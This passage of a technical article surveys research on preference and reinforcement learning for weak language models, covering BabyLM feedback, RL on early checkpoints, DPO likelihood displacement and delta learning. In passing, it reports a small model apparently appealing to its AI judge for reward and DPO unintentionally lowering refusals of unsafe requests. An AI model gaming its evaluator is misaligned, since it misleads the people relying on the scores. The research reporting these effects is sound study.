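| GLUE (language understanding, after further fine-tuning) | 53.14% | 52.46% |

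The gain in entity tracking makes sense, because writing a coherent story requires keeping track of its characters and objects. BLiMP measures which of two given sentences a model assigns a higher probability, while the feedback changed what the model wrote when continuing a story, so the flat BLiMP score doesn't mean that the feedback failed. But the models scored lowest on readability, so their writing remained ungrammatical.

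The same teacher supplied the rewards and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may reflect its scoring preferences. The highest-rated story from the 90-million-word model got full marks for creativity and includes the sentence "Perhaps she loved that, though she had seen sad old laughter." The highest-rated story from the 900-million-word model mentions "a great story", which the researchers describe as a direct appeal to the teacher's evaluation. They note that human ratings would make the results more convincing.

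### Learning to reply

Conversation was harder to improve. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) worked with a 125-million-parameter OPT model trained on the 100-million-word corpus. When asked what it liked to do in summer, the base model produced lines that resembled film dialogue, beginning with "What's the matter?"

The researchers built preference pairs by giving the model two turns of a telephone conversation and having it write the next one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote a better reply, which became the winner, and the model's own reply became the loser. They then trained the model for five rounds on different parts of the data, using either ORPO or CPO. Neither method uses a reference model. Both raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's and also train the model to imitate the winner, so any gain could come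 from the imitation as much as from the preference.

On a combined measure of cohesion, which includes vocabulary and consistent verb tenses, the base model scored 0.425, the best CPO model 0.496 and the best ORPO model 0.459. On BLiMP, the base model scored 70.5% and these two models about 75%, but the CPO and ORPO versions with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) scored only about 56%. Context window affected the results so much that it could also explain the apparent gain over the single base model in the comparison.

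People then gave yes-or-no judgements of ten dialogues between the teacher and the trained models. They found the best models' replies grammatical and cohesive, but not well worded, concise, appropriate or coherent. The teacher's turns received nearly the same marks. Talking to such a weak partner may have made the teacher's turns worse, or the test may have been too coarse to show a difference between them and the models' replies.

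In preliminary experiments, models trained on fewer than 100 million words repeated themselves or became incoherent during this training, and their rewards improved inconsistently. Salhan and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum amount of data before it can benefit from rewards. But more text did not always help, since models that were also trained on about 50 million words written for children, mostly news articles, couldn't keep up a conversation. The minimum therefore seems to depend on the kind of text as well as the amount.

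*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports six attempts to improve a small dialogue model, two with DPO and four with PPO. The PPO rewards included similarity to a target reply, a score from a language model and the teacher's confidence. The model scored 56.1% on the BLiMP grammar benchmark before feedback and between 55.1% and 56.4% afterwards, far below the competition baseline's 72.2%. The confidence reward rose consistently during training, but the model's grammar didn't improve with it.

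*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no model in the 2025 interaction track outperformed those trained without a teacher. The organisers merged the track into the main competition. However, most of the competition's tests measure general knowledge of language, and feedback on stories or replies does not necessarily improve that knowledge.

### Correct answers after 4 billion tokens

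In a much larger experiment, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. The earliest successful checkpoint had been trained on 4 billion tokens, or very roughly 3 billion words. That is far more than any BabyLM model is trained on, but only a fifth of the amount given by Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, for a model of this size.

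The feedback was a verifiable reward for correct final answers to mathematics problems, with a small bonus for good formatting. GRPO sampled 32 attempts at each problem, and this stage of training provided no worked solutions.

The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens answered about 2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly before reinforcement learning and about 18% after it. The test before reinforcement learning included eight worked examples in the prompt, because the checkpoints couldn't reliably follow a question-and-answer format and eight examples gave the best results. The test afterward included none, so the gain is unlikely to come just from learning how to present an answer.

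A model with a 2% success rate can still learn through GRPO. If every problem had the same 2% chance of being solved, a group of 32 attempts would contain at least one correct answer about 48% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so fewer groups would contain one, but there would still be enough correct answers for the model to learn from.

The 18% comes from a run that went well. For checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed only because of their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. In a failed run at 4 billion tokens, the model's first attempts barely improved, and pass@32 got worse. On held-out problems, the model earned only the reward for formatting. The reward on the training problems rose almost identically in the successful and failed runs, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed the failure.

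By 10 billion tokens, the failures had stopped. Reinforcement learning alone did better on the first attempt than SFT on one worked solution per problem, and about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. When SFT used all the available solutions, an average of 23 per problem, it did better than reinforcement learning when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. Showing the model many solutions to each problem taught it approaches it had not found on its own.

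SFT also lowered scores on six general tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Bansal and colleagues tried combining the two by calculating an update from each at every step and averaging them. This preserved the general abilities and gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but the model's first attempt was correct less often than with either method alone.

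### Relevant data mattered more than size

Reinforcement learning was less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems harder than those in GSM8K. It improved the 1B checkpoints, but at every stage of pretraining they still performed worse than checkpoints that had received SFT first. The researchers tried two ways to close the gap.

They first pretrained a 4B model on the same 50 billion tokens. It solved more MATH problems than the 1B model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger than the 1B model's. They then pretrained another 1B model with about 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics. This model gained substantially more from reinforcement learning than the original 1B model or the 4B model did, and reinforcement learning alone now matched SFT. Some of the extra text was solutions to problems in the style of MATH,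 so it partly served as demonstrations.

The original training text was already about 20% mathematics, more than in a typical web corpus. A model trained on 4 billion tokens of ordinary web text might therefore have been too weak for the same method to work.

How often the checkpoint already succeeds is a better guide than the token count. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. A developer can measure pass@k with little compute by sampling some answers before deciding whether to train. It predicts final performance better than it predicts the size of the gain, as the 4B model shows.

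Taking more attempts per problem did not make up for a weak start. In a separate test, the researchers trained a 1B model on problems it solved at most 8 times out of 64. Training with 5 attempts per problem reached about the same final accuracy as training with 64 and used much less computing. The extra attempts made each problem more informative but did not raise the limit on what the model learned.

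### Partly learned skills gain the most

It is hard to know what a model trained on web text had learned before feedback began. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by generating all the training text themselves. Their models had 100 million parameters and learned to solve arithmetic word problems about things like animals in a zoo. The researchers set each problem's difficulty by the number of calculations it needed, and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

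They pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 steps. It could solve nearly all of these within 128 attempts and some problems with 11 to 14 steps, but almost none with 15 to 20. They then applied GRPO, using 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty.

On problems with 2 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning made the first attempt correct more often but didn't improve pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps always improved pass@128 on the longer problems, including problems with 15 to 20 steps that the model had almost never solved. The largest reported improvement was 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't produce the same gains.

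A practical approach is therefore to train the model on problems it usually fails but sometimes solves. As the model improves, it will start to solve some problems that were previously too hard, and the developer can measure success rates again and choose new training problems.

A second experiment tested how little prior experience a model needs for reinforcement learning to work. During pretraining, the model saw problems of up to 20 steps in one setting but only the simplest, 2-step problems in another. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings at all lengths. The model learned to solve the second setting's longer problems, even at 20 steps, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not when it made up 0.1% or none. The model had already learned to do long calculations in the first setting, so it needed only basic familiarity with the second to do them there.

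Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict the next token but on a narrower set of data. They used problems with 11 to 14 steps and kept the total compute the same. On problems of that length, devoting 80% of the compute to mid-training and 20% to reinforcement learning produced the best first attempts. On problems with 15 to 20 steps, devoting 20% to mid-training and 80% to reinforcement learning was better. Combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems.

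Giving partial credit helped too. When most of the reward depended on how many steps were right and the rest on the final answer, first-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems rose by 4 to 5%.

### Concentrating or extending ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a large k.

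Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is 97%. If training makes it solve half the problems every time and the other half never, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@32 falls to 50%. Training has made some of the model's existing solutions more likely and eliminated others. If pass@32 also rises, the model is solving problems that it previously failed in 32 attempts, which counts as extending its ability.

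Zhang and colleagues describe work by Yang Yue and colleagues as the main evidence for concentration. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Evidence for extension comes largely from artificial tasks on which base models fail, such as combining functions in ways they have not seen.

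Bansal and colleagues attribute concentration to SFT. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they ran SFT first, SFT raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly while still raising pass@1. They suspect that a model already trained on solutions to the same problems has less left to learn from reinforcement learning.

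Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to problem difficulty. They found that training without a separate SFT stage concentrated the model's ability on problems like those in pretraining and extended it on problems slightly beyond them.

These explanations may be compatible. The pretraining text in the controlled study consisted of worked problems, so it could have had much the same effect as SFT. In both studies, reinforcement learning raised pass@k only slightly on problems whose solutions the model had already been trained heavily on, and more on problems where it still had solutions to find.

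The answer also depends on k. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5, pass@32 rises from 0.3% to 99.9%, but pass@100,000 barely changes, because the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem at least once in that many attempts. Pass@32 is the more useful measure for someone who wants to improve a weak model, because no user would ask the same question 100,000 times.

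### Why human comparisons may need a stronger start

The evidence from Bansal's and Zhang's teams comes entirely from training with verifiable rewards. An automatic check costs almost nothing and is rarely wrong, so training can use very many samples. A full run in Bansal and colleagues' experiment would check around 25 million solutions, since the GSM8K-style training set has about 80,000 problems and the model would attempt each one 32 times in each of ten passes.

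Human comparisons are much scarcer than automatic checks. OpenAI's Reddit summarisation project collected about 65,000. If people compared that many pairs of solutions from a model with a 2% success rate, about 2,600 pairs would contain at least one correct solution. The 25 million automatically checked attempts would include about 500,000 correct solutions, even if the model never improved.

The judgements would also be noisier. Someone comparing two solutions might prefer a neatly written wrong one to a messy correct one, especially if they hadn't worked through the problem. A reward model would learn what a correct solution looks like from those 2,600 pairs, some of them misjudged.

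Comparisons can reward partial progress, however, so on some tasks they might work with a weaker checkpoint than a right-or-wrong check would need. The minimum for human preference training could therefore be higher or lower than the 4 billion tokens in that result. Finding it would require people to compare samples from a series of checkpoints, with enough judgements at each to tell whether a poor result came from a weak checkpoint or an unlucky random seed.

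## Training on pairs the model did not write

If the worksheet-writing model never writes a thank-you note, a person or a stronger model can write one, and DPO can train on a pair that contains it. Whether the model then starts writing notes depends on the other response in the pair, because DPO only changes how likely one response is relative to the other.

### What one pair changes

Differentiating the DPO loss shows how a pair moves the model's parameters. The update is proportional to

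β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

where r̂(y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] is the implied reward from the DPO loss. The square brackets push the chosen response y_w up and the rejected response y_l down. The σ term sets the strength of the push. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the chosen response's implied reward is 2 points above the rejected one's.

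Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, and that each has its own logit, the score that a model exponentiates and normalises to get a probability. The model writes a worksheet 98% of the time, a warm note 1% of the time and a curt note 1% of the time. Training on a pair that prefers the warm note to the curt one raises the first note's logit, lowers the second's by the same amount and leaves the worksheet's alone. This is the result when the two logits have each moved by 2:

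| Response | Before | Weight after the change | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worksheet (default) | 98% | 0.98 | 93% |
| Warm note (chosen) | 1% | 0.01 × e² = 0.074 | 7% |
| Curt note (rejected) | 1% | 0.01 × e⁻² = 0.0014 | 0.1% |

The model now ranks the pair correctly by 55 to 1, and with β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. But a user would still get a worksheet 93% of the time. The loss would also be 0.51 if the worksheet's probability had risen to 99.9% and the notes split the remaining 0.1% in the same ratio, because the formula doesn't include the worksheet's probability.

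More training helps in this example, and the warm note reaches 50% once its logit has risen by about 4.6. But if judges prefer the warm note only 73% of the time, training settles when its logit has risen by 5 and the other note's has fallen by 5, which leaves the warm note at 60%. If both notes had started at 1 in a million, the warm one would end at about 0.015%.

The choice of rejected response matters a lot here. If the warm note is preferred and the worksheet rejected, raising the note's logit by 2 and lowering the worksheet's by 2 takes the note from 1% to 34% and the worksheet from 98% to 61%. So a developer with a weak model may raise the probability of a borrowed note more by pairing it with the model's own usual output. Salhan and colleagues built their dialogue pairs this way.

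### How both responses can become less likely

A real network computes the logits of all tokens from the same list of numbers, the hidden embedding, which it produces from the text so far. Each token's logit is the dot product of this embedding and the token's own list of numbers. When the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two lists have in common cancels out.

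In an invented example, each token is scored by how negative it is: 1.5 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Each step of training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, toward "Yes". After four steps, the logit of "No" has fallen by 2, the logit of "Never" has fallen by 3 and the logit of "Yes" has risen by 2. If the model started with 80% on "No", 15% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes", it ends with 22%, 2% and 76%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but the model now mostly gives the opposite answer, "Yes".

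Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during preference training. Their simplest experiments used statements that a model had to agree or disagree with in one token. The researchers chose the preferred token themselves, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Similar falls occurred in base models that had skipped SFT.

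Displacement can be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the notable increases were in variants such as lowercase "yes".

For longer responses, the researchers derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement:

CHES = ⟨ H_w, H_l ⟩ − ‖ H_w ‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets are an inner product, which is large when the two sums point the same way. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI judgements. Training on the groups with the highest scores made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on those with the lowest scores made them more likely. The number of edits separating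 the two texts didn't predict these changes, so a developer can't reliably find the harmful pairs by looking for similar wording.

When the researchers tried to train chat models to refuse more unsafe requests, displacement made the models refuse fewer. Each model wrote two replies per request, and another model judged which were refusals. For over 70% of requests, both replies were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead.

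The model had written these damaging pairs itself. DPO caused no displacement when other models had written the pairs and people had labelled them, so training on other models' responses can be safer when the two responses in a pair differ more clearly.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both chosen and rejected responses also lose probability on held-out test pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response wins more of its comparisons than the model's implied rewards predict. Some of the drop may therefore be a correction for responses that the model had overrated.

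### When the rejected response was already rare

Displacement from similar pairs can happen to any model. A weak model trained on other people's text faces a further risk, because it may give almost no probability to either response. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) identified a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to whatever the model already favours.

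This happens because a step that lowers one response's log probability also raises the logit of every other response in proportion to its current probability. In the three-response example, a step of size 2 against the curt note alone would raise the worksheet's logit by 1.96 and the warm note's by only 0.02. The warm note's probability would fall from 1% to about 0.15%, and the worksheet's would rise to 99.8%.

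The table above doesn't show this because the push in favour of the warm note exactly cancels the worksheet's gain. But real responses soon diverge. After that, each token's context occurs in only one of the two responses, so nothing within the rejected response offsets the downward push. Shared parameters can spread the effect to other text.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the problem to pairs with an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but the push against the rejected response can stay disproportionately large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes extra training before DPO to make the rejected responses more likely, so that DPO takes probability from them instead of from everything else. In its experiments, other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO.

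Changing the optimiser is another option. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes squeezing to the push against rejected responses, and gives a theoretical argument that an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions of the loss reduces squeezing.

Removing the push against rejected responses altogether would also remove a benefit. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of DPO's update and found that, late in training, this push helped to shape behaviour on unfamiliar data. This may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than SFT.

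### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

A weak model may also begin with a strong preference for the wrong response in a pair. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often DPO corrects this. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's human comparisons of assistant replies. When Pythia's loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop, training had reversed fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening the gap in pairs it already ranked correctly.

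The loss can fall a long way without reversing the model's preference for the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks a pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the logarithm of how many times likelier the rejected response is than the chosen one under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and a rejected response that starts 1,000 times likelier, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.41. The ratio can be much larger. If both responses have 100 tokens and each token in the rejected response is 1.65 times as likely as its counterpart in the chosen one, the ratio is about e^50, and the loss has to fall below 0.007.

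A model can improve even if training doesn't reverse its ranking of a pair. The ranking compares only two particular strings, and a model could learn to write good notes without ever making one specific note more likely than one specific worksheet. Length also distorts the ranking, since longer responses usually have lower total probability.

Chen and colleagues compared Pythia's ranking accuracy with its win rate as judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Training a model until it ranks the pairs correctly can therefore make its own writing worse. The researchers recommend a stronger reference model or fresh on-policy pairs, but someone with a weak model doesn't have a stronger one to use as the reference.

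### Fresh pairs or borrowed ones

On-policy pairs usually give better results than fixed pairs from elsewhere. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites eight studies in which on-policy methods significantly outperformed offline ones that used human feedback. Some of the on-policy methods got their labels from an AI judge, so those comparisons don't isolate the benefit of fresh samples. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment comes closer because it used human labels in both conditions.

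Squeezing is one possible explanation for the advantage. A model usually assigns high probability to a rejected response that it wrote itself, so lowering that response's probability frees probability for better responses.

Kim and colleagues give another explanation, based on how well the responses in the training pairs cover those of the ideal policy. They measure this with a number C, which is larger when the coverage is worse. C is at most the largest ratio of a response's probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the source that wrote the pairs. In a simplified model with Bradley-Terry preferences, learning from a fixed set of pairs to within an error ε can require a number of pairs proportional to C / ε². On-policy DPO needs a number proportional to C · log(1/ε), because each update improves the coverage of the next batch. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants,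 that is 10,000C pairs for the fixed set and 4.6C for on-policy DPO.

This result assumes that even the first on-policy batch is larger than a threshold that depends on C. If the ideal policy writes a particular note half the time and the starting model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio for that note is 5,000. On-policy training would therefore need a very large first batch to get started. The researchers point out that when a different model wrote the responses, that model's coverage is what matters. If an outside writer produces the note half the time, the ratio is 1.

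The theory therefore suggests using borrowed pairs for a behaviour that the model almost never shows, then switching to on-policy pairs once the model shows it regularly. Switching also helps in practice because, once training has made the worksheets rare, they become unlikely rejected responses, and training against them further can shift probability towards whatever has replaced them.

### Pairs in which both responses are weak

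*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by training on two responses it did not write, even if neither is better than its own, provided one is better than the other. The "delta" is the difference in quality between them. Imitating the better response would lower the model's quality to that response's level, while preference training can move the model in the direction of the difference until it surpasses both responses.

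The researchers tested this by counting bold section headings in the output of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Every prompt ended with a request for bolded sections. The same model wrote the training responses, each with an exact number of sections, which a program checked. The researchers used a rule, not a human or AI judge, to decide which response was preferred. They collected 16,384 training examples and measured the results on new prompts.

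| Training | Average number of bold sections |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on 9-section answers | 24.6 |
| SFT on 3-section answers | 4.4 |
| SFT on 2-section answers | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

The reversed pairs lowered the section count and the equal pairs hardly changed it, so the increase came from the direction of the difference within each pair, not from DPO in general. SFT on 3-section answers lowered the count because the model already wrote more than three.

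In a sample reply, the trained model had put nearly every word in bold, so the 81 sections did not mean the answer was better organised. DPO's loss compares "more" with "fewer" and has no term that identifies three as the right number, so training can push the count far beyond anything in the data. Even SFT overshot, with the 9-section answers, which suggests the count is a rather unstable measure.

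Changes were smaller on tests of general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B Llama model, using model size to decide which answer to label as better. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2 and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. In another test, they removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and kept GPT-4's judgements of the rest. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the 3B model's average from 57.8 to 59.0, but SFT on the winners lowered it to 54.0.

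### An 8B model with weaker teachers

The largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly developed model already trained on demonstrations to follow instructions. Its developers' preference data includes responses from models with about 70B parameters or more, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs of responses from two small models of the same family, and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

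| Preference data | Average of the chosen answers' writer | Its GSM8K score | Student's average after DPO | Student's GSM8K score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Its 0.4-point lead means little, since both teams picked the best of several runs with different random seeds. A second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, also improved about as much with the cheap pairs as with its developers' preference data. Its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the cheap pairs and to 54.8 with the developers' data.

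"Weak" describes the teachers' average performance, but on some tests they were much stronger than the student. On the MATH competition problems, Qwen 3B scored 63.1%, while the student improved from 31.2% to 42.6% and remained below its teacher. The GSM8K results with Qwen 1.5B are better evidence for the hypothesis, because the student was already almost 10 points ahead of that teacher and still improved by 3.8 points.

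Preferring the larger model's response worked about as well as having GPT-4o judge each pair. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule. But the rule can favor the worse response. After training on the Qwen 3B pairs, the student's average score for resisting attempts to trick it into unsafe answers fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers suspect this happened because Qwen 3B is itself easier to trick than Qwen 1.5B.

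They also made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models between 0.5B and 72B, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Larger score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers generally led to larger gains, which levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points.

The chosen answers needed to be only about as good as the student's own, and better ones added little. Answers from Qwen 1.5B, which was well below the student's level, helped less than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers predicted. SFT helped only when a stronger model had written the answers. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones improved the student more than SFT on the 72B model's answers, but the student had already gone through SFT on data from strong sources and may have had little left to gain from more SFT.

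Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72B model and their rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model, and the probability of both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than the student's, DPO may teach it to avoid good behaviour. This is a serious concern for a weak base model, because both answers in almost any pair written by competent people would be far better than its own. Pairing a good answer with the model's own poor one should reduce the problem.

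### Would it work for a weak student?

Geng and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of why weak pairs can help. The student and two teachers are classifiers that label points as 0 or 1, each described by a vector. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the ideal classifier's vector and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A higher cosine means higher accuracy. Training moves the student along the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's, and it can improve the student if

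( α_c − α_r ) · ( 1 − α₀² ) − α₀ · N > 0

The first term is the useful part of the difference between the teachers. N measures how much that difference reinforces the student's existing errors. Errors from separate sources rarely point in the same direction in a space with many dimensions, so N is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would improve the student if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

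A student that guesses at random has α₀ = 0, which removes the second term, so pairing any better teacher with any worse one would help. This result may not carry over to weak language models, because a classifier with two labels can always produce either one, whereas a language model has difficulty producing a response it gives a probability of 1 in a million.

The language experiments avoid that difficulty too. All the students had already learned to follow instructions. Llama wrote about six bold sections per answer before training and had written the training answers itself, so the experiment greatly increased a behaviour that was already common. That behaviour could also increase gradually, one section at a time. A model that only writes worksheets may have no similarly gradual way to learn to write a thank-you note.

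People did not supply the preferences either. The headings experiment chose the preferred responses by a fixed rule, the large recipe chose them by model size, and even the original Tülu 3 data relied on GPT-4o. Size labels were easy enough to produce for up to 264,806 pairs, about four times as many comparisons as OpenAI collected for its Reddit summaries. The results show that DPO can use a rough signal about quality, but not how many human judgements a weak base model would need.

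SFT's disadvantage in these experiments also depends on the student already being capable. Imitating 3-section answers lowered the section count because the model already averaged 5.9 sections. If it had written none, the same training would probably have raised the count.

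## Whether demonstrations must come before preferences

In the standard pipeline, a model imitates demonstrations before it is trained on comparisons. A model that never writes thank-you notes, for example, can learn to write them by imitating some. But demonstrations take effort to write, and on a fixed budget, paying for them leaves less money for comparisons. Several groups have therefore tested whether a base model needs demonstrations before preference training works, and if so, how many.

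### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, measured the trade-off in over 1,000 training runs. Each run used a fixed total of between 100 and 20,000 examples, of which all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none were demonstrations and the rest were preference pairs. They trained the model on the demonstrations with SFT and then on the pairs, usually with DPO. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They mainly used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the comparison on smaller models down to 1B.

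| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries by Reddit users | Human comparisons from OpenAI's Reddit project | GPT-4o compares the output with a reference summary |
| Helpful answers | Top-rated responses from the HelpSteer datasets | Top-rated against lowest-rated responses from the same datasets | GPT-4o compares the output with a reference answer |
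| Following precise instructions | Synthetic examples from Tülu 3 | Synthetic pairs from Tülu 3 | Automatic check of each instruction |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions, kept if the final answer was right | A fine-tuned Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K |

Only the summarisation task used human-written demonstrations. The helpfulness task used human ratings of responses that came mostly from language models, and the other two tasks used only synthetic data.

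With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger datasets, the best mix usually contained more preference pairs than demonstrations. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations. However, training only on pairs gave worse results than including some demonstrations. In mathematics, the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

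These comparisons assume that a demonstration costs as much as a judgement. That is roughly right, since Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a human judgement. At those prices, 1,000 demonstrations would cost $500 to $1,000 and 9,000 judgements about $6,000, so a developer would save little by leaving out the demonstrations.

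### Preferences straight on a base model

When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on Llama base models, the 1B and 3B models improved little or not at all on any of the four tasks. The 8B model eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but only after training on many preference pairs, and it improved only modestly in mathematics. SFT improved all three sizes steadily as the amount of data grew. The researchers call this failure of DPO a cold-start problem.

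They then fixed the budget at 10,000 examples for the 8B model and made 0, 100 or 1,000 of them demonstrations. Spending even this small part of the budget on SFT improved results on math tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually. The pattern was the same when KTO replaced DPO, although the developers of KTO had found that larger Llama models did not need demonstrations.

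How the researchers made the mathematics pairs may have contributed to the problem. They wanted one dataset for all their models, and a base model's own solutions would have been poor, so they sampled solutions from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. The run with "no demonstrations" therefore depended on them indirectly. More importantly, both solutions in a pair probably used a step-by-step layout that the base model rarely produced, so DPO could teach it little about that layout.

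The scoring may have weakened the lesson further. GPT-4o gave 3 points out of 5 to a wrong solution in the perfect layout and 4 to a correct solution in an imperfect one, so some pairs could have rewarded the model for departing from the layout. The study included no pairs that set a good solution against one of the base model's own one-line answers.

### Missing skill or missing format

The cold-start problem in mathematics has two obvious explanations. The base model may have been unable to solve the problems, or it may have been able to solve many of them but didn't write out the steps that would have led it to the answer.

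The researchers read answers to 50 randomly chosen GSM8K problems and recorded whether the final answer was right, whether the model showed reasoning in several steps, and whether it used the exact layout the prompt asked for. They did not check whether the steps were correct. The base model often replied with a word or short phrase, despite the instruction to work step by step. DPO on 10,000 pairs produced more reasoning but not the required layout, and it did not meaningfully raise accuracy. Using a tenth of the budget for SFT fixed the layout and raised accuracy substantially.

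Answer lengths from a sample of 50 problems follow the same pattern:

| Training of the 8B model | Average length in characters |
| --- | --- |
| None | 289 |
| SFT on 1,000 demonstrations | 426 |
| SFT on 1,000, then DPO on 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| DPO on 10,000 pairs | 568 |
| (Solutions in the training data) | (457) |

The extra text produced after DPO alone was often rambling. In one problem, two pairs of high heels together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200. After DPO alone, it set up algebra and then repeated a meaningless line about the total cost until the sample ended. After SFT alone, it set out the steps neatly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them, and got $94. After SFT and then DPO, it got $104.

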